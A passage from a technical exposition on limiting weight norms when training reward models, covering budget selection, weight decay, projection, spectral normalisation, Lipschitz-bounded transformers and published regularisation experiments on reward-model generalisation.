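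Real-valued inputs such as hidden states add a further problem, because a circuit must first convert them to bits. The last bit of a 16-bit number between 0 and 1 changes each time the number moves by $1/65{,}536$. A continuous function that reproduces this bit therefore needs a slope of at least 65,536.

Kolmogorov proved that any continuous function of several variables can be built in a few levels from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Limiting the number of levels and the number of inputs to each part therefore excludes no continuous function. But the one-variable functions can be so irregular that no useful rate follows, and getting one also requires the parts to be smooth.

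Counting circuits shows, without using norms, that efficient computation limits the amount of data needed. There are at most $(16\times1{,}016^2)^{1{,}000}$ circuits with 16 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates, and the logarithm of this number is about 16,600. By the bound for a finite set of functions, about 830,000 examples bring the gap between training and population error below 0.1 for all of these circuits. The obstacle is finding the right circuit. For example, a cipher is efficient to compute, but its designers intend that no efficient algorithm can predict its output from examples.

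### Choosing the budget from data

Developers know neither $\gamma$ nor the constants, but they can train with several budgets and compare the results. The classes are nested, because every network within a budget of 4 is also within a budget of 8. A sensible smallest budget is the largest reward the network has to produce, divided by the norm of its inputs. To find the largest budget, developers can train once without a constraint and compute the product norm of the result, since a higher budget would not have changed that training run. Doubling from the smallest budget to the largest usually gives about ten candidates. If the network has no biases, developers can keep the norm of every hidden layer at 1 and vary only the norm of the output layer, because any network within the budget can be rescaled into this form.

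Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s, chooses among such classes without extra data. For each budget $K_j$, developers compute a limit $\text{pen}_j$ on the gap between training and population risk, and pick the network with the smallest sum of training risk and $\text{pen}_j$. To make all the limits hold at once with probability $1-\delta$, they give the $j$-th budget a failure probability of $\delta/(j(j+1))$, since these add up to at most $\delta$. If $f_j$ is the best function within budget $K_j$ and $\hat f$ is the chosen network, then for every $j$

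$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R_n(\hat f)+\text{pen}_{\hat\jmath}\le\hat R_n(f_j)+\text{pen}_j\le R(f_j)+2\,\text{pen}_j,$$

where $\hat\jmath$ is the index of the chosen budget. The chosen network is therefore about as good as if developers had known in advance which budget gives the best trade-off. They do not need to know how smooth the target is.

The method's weakness is that a loose penalty leads to too small a budget. The following table uses the penalties for the three-layer reward model with 100,000 comparisons, together with invented but plausible losses in nats.

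| Budget | Training loss | Penalty | Sum | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Structural risk minimisation would choose a budget of 2, although a budget of 8 predicts new choices better.

Choosing the budget on held-out data avoids this problem because it measures the gap directly. With 10,000 held-out comparisons and four budgets, by Hoeffding's inequality, there is a 95% probability that every measured share of misordered pairs is within 1.6 percentage points of its true value. The budget with the lowest measured share then has a true share within 3.2 points of the best of the four. With 1,000 budgets, the 1.6-point margin of error rises only to 2.3 points, so trying many budgets adds little error. By comparison, the norm bound left a gap of 16 points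 for the same network, even with a well-chosen margin.

The same inequality is much weaker for the Bradley–Terry loss itself if developers do not clip the rewards. At a budget of 8, the loss can vary by 16 nats, so the inequality guarantees only that the measured average is within about 0.25 nats of the true average. Clipping the rewards to between $-1$ and $1$ reduces this margin to 0.03 nats.

Developers who penalise the norm instead of capping it can choose the strength of the penalty in the same way. Yang and Zhou prove that for shallow networks a penalty achieves the same rate as a cap if its strength shrinks at the right speed, roughly $n^{-0.58}$ for 16 inputs and $\alpha=1$. That speed also depends on the unknown smoothness.

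The held-out examples must be independent of the training examples. For preference data, this means putting all the comparisons for a prompt on the same side of the split. If a prompt appears on both sides, a network that has memorised a rater's mistakes on it can score well on the held-out comparisons, and the selection will favour budgets that are too large.

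## Enforcing the budget during training

An ordinary training step can push the weights past any norm budget, so developers have to enforce the budget during training. Some methods only discourage large weights, while others guarantee a limit at every step. The methods also differ in which norm they control.

### Penalties and caps

Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss and minimises $\hat R_n(f)+\lambda\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2$ for some strength $\lambda$. Ivanov regularisation minimises the training loss alone under a norm budget, which is a hard cap such as $\|W_j\|_F\le c$ for every layer.

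For linear models with convex losses, every norm penalty gives the same solution as some cap on the norm. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $(w-3)^2$. Adding a penalty of $0.5w^2$ moves the minimum from 3 to 2, as a cap of 2 would. But the penalty strength that matches a given cap depends on the data. If the loss were $(w-6)^2$, the same penalty would move the minimum to 4, while the cap would still give 2.

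Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, explain why this correspondence fails for deep networks. It holds only where the penalised loss has stopped changing, but developers usually stop training earlier, when validation accuracy levels off. The resulting network may lie outside the cap the penalty was meant to represent. They also compare the two methods for limiting how far fine-tuning moves each layer of a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-101, in Frobenius norm. On a dataset of aircraft, accuracy was 51.8% with no limit, 60.2% with a penalty and 69.6% with a cap. The cap beat the penalty on six of seven datasets, though on one of the six the difference was well within the variation between runs.

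A penalty can still support a guarantee. A reward model that always outputs zero has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69 and no penalty. If training ends with a penalised loss below 0.69, the squared norms must sum to less than $0.69/\lambda$, and the product norm of $d$ layers is at most $(0.69/(d\lambda))^{d/2}$. For three layers, this limits the product norm to 8 when $\lambda=0.058$, but only to 111 when $\lambda=0.01$. Developers can usually get a tighter guarantee by fixing a series of budgets in advance, as in structural risk minimisation, then measuring the product norm after training and using the guarantee for the smallest budget that contains it. Computing the penalty takes one pass over the weights per step.

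### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as a penalty on the squared norm. Adam, the basis of most optimisers used to train language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The gradient of a penalty in the loss is divided by the same estimate, so the penalty has less effect on weights with large gradients. AdamW avoids this by subtracting $\eta\lambda w$ from each weight $w$ directly, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the decay.

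Xie and Li (2024) show in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW with weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ uses the whole dataset at every step and converges, then under mild conditions on its settings it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the training loss with every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. This caps the size of each entry but only loosely limits the Frobenius and spectral norms. With $\lambda=0.1$, a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix with every entry equal to 10 satisfies the cap, but its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 40,960.

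A short fine-tuning run is also unlikely to get near this limit. Over 10,000 steps with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the decay alone multiplies each weight by $e^{-0.01}$, shrinking it by about 1%. So in practice, weight decay in AdamW discourages growth but doesn't guarantee a useful bound.

With a newer optimiser, Muon, the same decay does guarantee a bound. Muon sets all the singular values of each update matrix to about 1, then multiplies the matrix by $\eta$. One step can therefore raise a layer's spectral norm by at most about $\eta$, while the decay lowers it by $\eta\lambda\|W\|$. The two balance at $\|W\|=1/\lambda$. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves this result more generally, for any norm in which the updates are bounded.

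*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' norm limits. Each layer's limit is $1/\lambda$, or its initial norm if that is larger. For three layers with initial norms below 2, the bound is about 8 at $\lambda=0.5$ and about 1,000 at $\lambda=0.1$. For thirty such layers at $\lambda=0.1$, it is about $10^{30}$.

### Why normalisation layers can cancel the decay

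If a weight matrix comes directly before layer normalisation, dividing the matrix by 10 barely changes the output, because the normalisation undoes the division. Weight decay can therefore shrink the matrix, and the product norm with it, without making the function simpler.

Batch normalisation divides each unit's value by its standard deviation over a batch of examples and multiplies it by a learned scale. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive the layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of learned scale to standard deviation. Dividing the preceding weights by 10 divides the standard deviations by 10, so the normalisation layer's constant becomes 10 times larger and the Lipschitz constant of the two layers together stays the same. A Lipschitz bound that leaves out the normalisation layers is therefore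 invalid.

Decay still affects training because it changes how far each step turns the weights. If a matrix followed by normalisation triples in size, its gradient shrinks to a third. Each step is then a third as long and moves a matrix three times as large, so it turns the matrix by a ninth of the angle. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) describes this as a change in the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that in an image classifier trained without decay, the first layer's effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs. Training without decay but with the effective learning rates copied from a run with decay recovered almost all of decay's benefit to test accuracy. Adding decay to the top layer recovered the rest.

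*FixNorm* (2021) notes that the argument about scale does not apply to layers without normalisation after them. A reward model's head is such a layer, so weight decay on the head does limit the function. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that decay on a normalisation layer's learned scales can also regularise, provided that some path from that layer to the output has no further normalisation. In a typical transformer, only the final normalisation layer meets this condition.

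### Projection after each step

To enforce a cap exactly, developers can take an ordinary optimiser step and then replace each matrix by

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|/c)}.$$

The projection leaves a matrix unchanged if its norm is at most $c$, and otherwise scales it down to norm $c$. The earlier example $A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ has a Frobenius norm of 7.07, so with $c=2$ the projection divides every entry by 3.54. Capping each of three layers at 2 keeps the product of their norms within a budget of 8, whichever optimiser produced the step. For the Frobenius norm and the largest row sum, the computation is exact and takes one pass over the weights.

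In a ReLU network without biases, dividing one layer's weights by 3.54 divides every output by 3.54, so the projection itself does not change how a reward model ranks completions. It affects the ranking only through later training, which has to reduce the loss with smaller weights.

Gouk and colleagues (2018) tested projection on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, spectral caps raised the accuracy of a network with batch normalisation from 64.2% to 70.2%. The gain was smaller for a wide residual network, from 78.3% to 79.0%. They capped the normalisation layers too because of the scale problem above.

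They also fitted networks to $\sin(x)+\tfrac15\cos(19x)$. With a cap of 1 on every layer, the networks failed to learn even the slow component, $\sin(x)$, although its Lipschitz constant is only 1. They attribute this to how the optimiser moves through the capped weights. A budget large enough for a network to represent the target function may therefore be too small for training to succeed.

### Spectral normalisation

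Capping the spectral norm requires the largest singular value, and a full singular value decomposition at every step would be slow. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates this value by power iteration and divides the matrix by the estimate, which gives the layer a spectral norm of about 1. The researchers developed the method for discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones.

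Power iteration starts from any vector $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with $A^\top Ax$. The estimate of the spectral norm is $\|Ax\|/\|x\|$. For the matrix $A$ above, starting with $x=(1,0)$ gives $Ax=(3,4)$ and $A^\top(3,4)=(25,20)$, which is a multiple of $(5,4)$. The second step gives $A(5,4)=(15,40)$ and $A^\top(15,40)=(205,200)$, which is a multiple of $(41,40)$.

| Steps | Direction of $x$ | $Ax$ | Estimate |
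|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | (15, 40) | 6.672 |
| 2 | (41, 40) | (123, 364) | 6.7077 |

The true value is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.7082$. Each step brings $x$ closer to $(1,1)$, the direction $A$ stretches most, by shrinking the relative size of the other component by a factor of $45/5=9$. If the two largest singular values were 1 and 0.99, the factor would be only 1.02 and convergence would be very slow.

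An estimate that has not converged is always too low, as Gouk and colleagues point out in the same 2018 paper, so dividing by it leaves the matrix above its cap. For example, dividing $A$ by the initial estimate of 5 gives a norm of 1.34 instead of 1. A few power iterations per step are enough to control the norm approximately, but certifying the bound requires computing the largest singular value accurately at the end of training. Each power iteration takes two matrix–vector products, which is less work than training on one extra token.

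Miyato and colleagues prefer the spectral norm to the Frobenius norm because a Frobenius limit favours matrices that use few directions. With a Frobenius norm of 2, a rank-one matrix stretches one direction by 2, while a multiple of the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix scales every direction by only about 0.03. A spectral cap of 2 allows a stretch of 2 in every direction, but a layer of that width can then have a Frobenius norm of 128. Spectral normalisation therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant, but without a further limit it does not give the statistical guarantees of the Frobenius bound.

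*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, also covers gradient penalties, which discourage steep changes in the output at chosen inputs. They don't certify a bound, because the function can still be steep at other inputs, including those that a policy starts to produce later in its training.

### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models of up to 145 million parameters with a limit on every weight matrix throughout training. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the architecture had to change as well. An ordinary residual connection outputs $x+\text{block}(x)$, which can double a difference between inputs at every layer even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They replaced it with a weighted average,

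$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of residual connections. In attention, they divided the scores by the dimension of the vectors instead of its square root, and divided the output by 3. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled the GELU activation so that its slope never exceeds 1, and capped the size of the token embeddings.

"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" compares seven ways to limit the spectral norm of the weights, rescaled for the shape of each matrix. One of its two new methods, the spectral hammer, finds the largest singular value and sets it to the cap. This doesn't guarantee that the norm stays within the cap, because several singular values can exceed it at once. For example, if the cap is 2 and the matrix $A$ has singular values 6.71 and 2.24, the hammer reduces 6.71 to 2 but leaves 2.24 unchanged, so the norm is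 still above the cap.

The spectral soft cap acts on all of a weight matrix's singular values. It maps each value $s$ to $u=s-\alpha s^3$ and then $u$ to $u+\alpha u^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37, while 1 becomes 0.97 and 0.5 hardly changes. Developers can compute this with matrix multiplications alone, without finding the singular values. Because Muon's updates have a known size, developers can solve for the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the singular values under the cap after every step. AdamW does not control the size of its updates in this way, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

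In about 2,400 runs on small networks, Muon produced lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Of two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. On Shakespeare text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, although the baseline may not have been well tuned.

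The results were much worse on internet text with 145 million parameters. The table gives the accuracy of next-token prediction.

| Method | Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
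| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as many tokens. The hard cap in the table more closely approximates cutting off all singular values at the cap. Training diverged with the changed architecture and no limit on the weights.

The bound grows so fast because a cap of 8 lets each two-matrix block magnify differences up to 64-fold. The bound for an attention layer also grows with the square of its input's size, which can itself increase from layer to layer. (The formula for two-matrix blocks divides by GELU's largest slope although the rescaling has already done so. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by less than a tenth.)

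Even a bound of 10 is weak for a reward model, because replacing one token can move its embedding by up to 2 in the paper's units, which could change the score by 20. Still, the trained networks were far from their worst case. On one large batch, the largest activation in the model with a bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The bound therefore greatly overstates the network's likely sensitivity on ordinary text, but it is the only certified limit on that sensitivity.

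Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the caps and relied on sweeps. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) similarly says that computed Lipschitz constants can be so loose that developers set the related hyperparameters by search. Newhouse and colleagues also had to allow for errors in power iteration. With two iterations per step, the weights exceeded their caps by around 10%, and an excess of that size in each of 30 layers multiplies the product of the layers' norms by about 17.

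Later work on larger models has concentrated on keeping training stable. *Muown* (2026) tracked a model with 500 million parameters and found that spectral norms under Muon rose together with the length of the longest row. Fixing the row lengths at their initial values removed the steady growth and prevented divergence at the highest learning rate tested. *Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 when Muon trained a medium-sized language model at a high learning rate, and below 10 when the optimiser clipped the singular values of its updates. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) proposes a version of Muon that holds each matrix's spectral norm at a set value. None of these papers appears to report a Lipschitz bound for a whole network, so the largest language model with a certified bound may still be one with 145 million parameters.

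### A score head on a pretrained backbone

Developers who build a reward model or monitor on a pretrained language model (the backbone) can cap the norm of the head's weights, of the change that fine-tuning makes to the backbone's weights, or of each layer's weights.

The head's norm is the easiest to cap. Suppose the final normalisation layer gives every hidden state a length of 64, and the head is a weight vector of length at most $1/32$. All scores then lie between $-2$ and $2$. If the backbone is frozen, the linear bound limits the Rademacher complexity for 100,000 examples to at most about 0.006. If the backbone is trained too, the scores stay in the same range, which helps to keep the Bradley–Terry loss curved. But the backbone could learn hidden states that fit arbitrary labels, so the only certified limit on the complexity is 2.

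To cap the update, developers project the distance from the pretrained weights $W_0$ instead of the weights themselves:

$$W\;\leftarrow\;W_0+\frac{W-W_0}{\max(1,\|W-W_0\|_F/c)}.$$

This requires keeping a second copy of the weights in memory. Gouk and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for fine-tuned plain networks that measures distance by the largest row sum of the change in the weights. Suppose a single-output network has three layers of width 4,096, every layer has row sums of at most 1 before and after fine-tuning, and no row sum of the change exceeds 0.1. For input coordinates of size at most 1, a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, and 100,000 examples, the main term of the bound is 0.09. But the bound contains a factor of 2 for every layer, and for 30 such layers the same term is about $10^8$.

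Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains an update $UV$, where $U$ has, say, 16 columns and $V$ has 16 rows. The Frobenius norm of $UV$ is at most the product of the norms of $U$ and $V$, so capping each of those norms at 0.5 caps the norm of the update at 0.25. Implementations often multiply $UV$ by a constant, which the cap must include. Weight decay on $U$ and $V$ pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Low rank also keeps the Frobenius norm closer to the spectral norm. It is at most 4 times the spectral norm for an update of rank 16, compared with up to 64 times for an unrestricted matrix of width 4,096.

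For a deep transformer, an update cap guarantees that each matrix stays close to its pretrained value and that its spectral norm rises by at most $c$. The cap alone does not give a useful bound on the estimation error.

Capping every layer could in principle certify the whole network, but pretrained weights rarely fit under a small cap. If a backbone matrix has a Frobenius norm of 64, the first projection to a cap of 2 divides it by 32 and is likely to destroy much of what the backbone learned in pretraining. The caps would have to be in place from the start of pretraining, which currently reduces accuracy substantially. They are much easier to use on a small network on top of a frozen backbone, such as the three-layer network in the earlier examples.

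### What to log

The most useful record is each trained layer's Frobenius norm, spectral norm and distance from its pretrained weights. Logging these by layer shows where growth starts. In *Musec*'s experiments, for instance, an existing method that clips only the attention query and key matrices left the other matrices with high norms. Developers should compute the final norms from the deployed weights and include the learned scales of the normalisation layers.

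When computing the product norm, adding the logarithms of the layers' norms is safer than multiplying the norms, because the product can overflow. A value of $10^{264}$, for example, is far beyond the largest 32-bit floating-point number, which is about $3\times10^{38}$.

Enforcing the budget requires measuring activation norms because the guarantees assume a maximum input length $B$. If fine-tuning increases the scales of the final normalisation layer so that hidden states grow from length 64 to 80, a capped head can produce scores 25% larger than before. Activations far below their theoretical maximum suggest that the bound is loose, but the observed maximum can't safely replace the theoretical one because a new input could produce a larger activation.

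The training loss is most informative when it excludes the penalty and is reported alongside the share of steps in which the projection changed each layer. If the projection never changed any weights, the cap had no effect on that run. If it changed them at nearly every step and the training loss stayed high, the budget may be too small or the learning rate too high, so it is worth lowering the learning rate before raising the budget.

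## Fitting a reward model: measured effects and preferences that are not smooth

Since 2024, several groups have tried to stop reward models from overfitting by adding a term to the training loss. The methods whose effects have been measured best act on hidden states or scores and do not limit the weight norms, so their results are only indirect evidence about norm bounds. The same experiments also give reason to doubt that the target function is smooth, because a small mistake can ruin an answer while barely changing its hidden state.

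### Hidden states that can still predict text

A new reward head starts with random weights, and training it together with the backbone can distort features that the backbone learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head and minimised

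$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}.$$

In the version that worked most reliably, $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ is low when the network gives the chosen completions a high probability, so the same hidden states have to support both reward prediction and text generation. Yang and colleagues motivate the extra term by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model during training. They then drop the exact relation between reward and policy that the derivation requires, so it doesn't guarantee that the term prevents exploitation.

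They trained gemma-2B-it, a language model with about two billion parameters, on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two datasets with different prompts and responses.

| Comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone, nonlinear head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
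| 400,000 | Standard training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | Added text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone, nonlinear head | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | Added text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The text loss helped more when there was less data, as we would expect from a method that reduces estimation error. With 40,000 comparisons, it did better on both of the other datasets than standard training did with 400,000. But the text loss doesn't limit the weights or the scores, so a norm bound would not reflect the improvement.

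The reward model with a frozen backbone did worst, and ten times more data did not change its accuracy on Unified-Feedback. The main problem was therefore either that the features could not support a better reward model (approximation error) or that training failed to find one, rather than the finite sample. Freezing the backbone makes a guarantee easy to compute, but in this experiment it lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

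### What grows during training

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the norm of the reward head. The reward is the head's norm times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them, so a reward can grow through any of the three. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained with four random seeds, the head's norm started at about 1 and stayed within about 2% of that value, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected completions grew steadily during training.

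The head hardly moves because its gradient is small. The gradient's size is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice, multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. The distance is small early in training, and the probability is small later.

A cap of 1.05 on the head's norm would therefore have changed nothing in these runs. It would not have limited the rewards much either, because hidden states in the larger Llama model had a length of about 92, so a head of norm 1 could in principle give any reward between $-92$ and $92$. In the larger Qwen model the length was about 180. Capping the head's norm is useful only if developers also control the length of the hidden states.

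Hong and colleagues attribute overfitting to the spread of hidden-state lengths. This is doubtful for the Llama model, because their plots show lengths between about 91 and 93, and a 2% change in length alone changes a reward by only 2%. The growing distance between chosen and rejected states is a likelier cause, since it directly increases reward differences.

### Penalising the scores

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. For a batch of $b$ comparisons the penalty is

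$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\big(r_{c,i}+r_{r,i}\big)\right)^2,$$

where $r_{c,i}$ and $r_{r,i}$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected completions. This formula penalises only the batch's average reward. A pair with rewards of 100 and $-100$ averages zero and incurs no penalty, while a pair with rewards of 3 and 1 incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$. The gradient in the paper is proportional to each individual reward, but it belongs to a different penalty, the average squared reward, which would be 10,000 for the first pair and 5 for the second. If the experiments used the formula above, the penalty discouraged the average reward from drifting between prompts, but it did not directly limit the difference within a pair.

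In the main experiment, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human raters. They trained on 51,200 comparisons and tested on new prompts, on responses from language models not used to generate the training data, and on both combined. For standard training, Kendall's $\tau$ (the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently) fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The sum-to-zero penalty gave the best agreement with ArmoRM in every test.

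A harsher limit on the scores did worse than standard training in every test. It divided the reward difference by $\sqrt{r_c^2+r_r^2}$, which caps its magnitude at $\sqrt2$, so the model could never predict a preference stronger than about 80%, however clear the comparison was.

Hong and colleagues also used the penalty to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ only subtly in substance, to compare it with a published model trained by standard methods.

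| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (published model) | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. This may still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward model performs. In their own test, a policy trained with the 0.001 model won 9.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while one trained with the published model won 8.4%. The first policy's answers were also 39% shorter.

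An independent retest found no average gain. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained gemma-2b-it on 80,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Standard training averaged 72.25%, and the sum-to-zero penalty averaged 72.23%. Controlling the length of the hidden states by adding layer normalisation before the head also gave 72.25%.

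### Equal scores for paraphrases

A general limit on scores also shrinks differences that ought to be large. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, penalise differences only where there should be none. They used a language model to paraphrase each response $y$ in a set of rated responses as $\tilde y$, and minimised

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

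where $s$ is the rating and $\alpha=10$.

To test the method, the researchers altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or putting quotation marks around both responses. Ten leading reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the loss came from the benchmark itself, because the right solution to its mathematics problems always has the final answer in a box, while the wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

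The next table compares standard training with the paraphrase penalty, starting from the same Llama 3 model.

| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | Penalty, original pairs | Penalty, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

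Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halves the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that improvement arises because accuracy on the original pairs fell by 4.2 points. But accuracy on altered pairs also rose by 3 to 4 points in every category except Safety, even though the training data contained only paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples gave smaller gains in those three categories, so the penalty helped beyond supplying extra data. When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied such responses for fine-tuning, a language model judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of cases.

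The paraphrase penalty reduces differences in reward between texts with the same meaning, but still allows the reward to change sharply elsewhere. A norm cap limits how sharply the reward can change in every direction, including between a right answer and a wrong one.

### What the experiments show about weight norms

Only the measurements of the head's norm concern weights directly, and they show that a cap on the head alone can be irrelevant. The other methods change hidden states or scores, so their successes or failures don't establish whether a weight cap would help.

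A limit on the distance from the pretrained weights would be a closer test. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) uses a related idea when it trains a preference head on a language model, discouraging the model from drifting from its fine-tuned starting point. To isolate the effect of the norm, developers could train the same reward model under several different limits on its distance from the pretrained weights, keep the data and learning-rate search the same, and compare accuracy on held-out prompts.

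### Smooth in what distance?

The approximation theorems of Huang and colleagues and the regret theorem of Luo and colleagues assume that inputs close together have similar target values. Whether this is true for text depends on how we measure distance.

One of the RewardBench pairs that Xie and colleagues reproduce consists of two short programs that differ by a single character. Each should return the largest prime factor of a number $n$ that is not itself prime. The correct program checks whether each divisor $j$ is prime. The wrong one checks $n$ instead, so it always returns 1, even for 13,195, where the right answer is 29.

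The reward is therefore very steep when distance is measured by the number of changed characters. Similarly, one wrong step can spoil a forty-line proof that is otherwise unchanged. The reward can also stay flat between distant texts, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. Any reward on a finite set of texts has some Lipschitz constant, so what matters is how large it is.

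Breaking a proof into steps helps with part of the problem. A proof is valid if all its steps are valid, so its score could be the lowest of its step scores. This minimum never changes by more than the largest change in any one step's score, and it fits the sparse compositional form that Huang and colleagues study. But each step's score must still change sharply when a single sign is wrong.

The distance between hidden states is what matters for a reward head. Xie and colleagues measured this distance across the four categories of RewardBench. Reasoning pairs were the closest together, while Safety and Chat pairs were much farther apart. This makes sense because correct and incorrect programs can be nearly identical, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer share few words.

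### Close pairs also receive weak updates

Small distances slow learning as well. For a comparison with reward difference $z$, the gradient with respect to the head's weights has size

$$\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\|h_c-h_r\|.$$

The first factor measures the model's error, and the second is the distance between the hidden states of the two completions. For the same error, a close pair produces a smaller update than a distant one.

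Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form for the backbone's gradient. They assume that hidden states close to each other have similar sensitivities to the backbone's weights. This isn't guaranteed, but in practice distance predicted the full gradient well, with a correlation of 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training.

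If the backbone is frozen, the effect on the pair's own reward difference is stronger still. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ increases $z$ by $\eta(1-\sigma(z))\|h_c-h_r\|^2$. For the same error $1-\sigma(z)$, $z$ increases 10,000 times less for a pair with $\|h_c-h_r\|=0.01$ than for a pair with $\|h_c-h_r\|=1$.

Their method, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by $\mu/\|h_c-h_r\|$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance. Training treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The factor cancels one of the two powers of distance, so the ratio in the example falls from 10,000 to 100. The table gives RewardBench accuracy after training on 80,000 comparisons.

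| Backbone | Training data | Reasoning, standard | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 75.24 | 76.96 |
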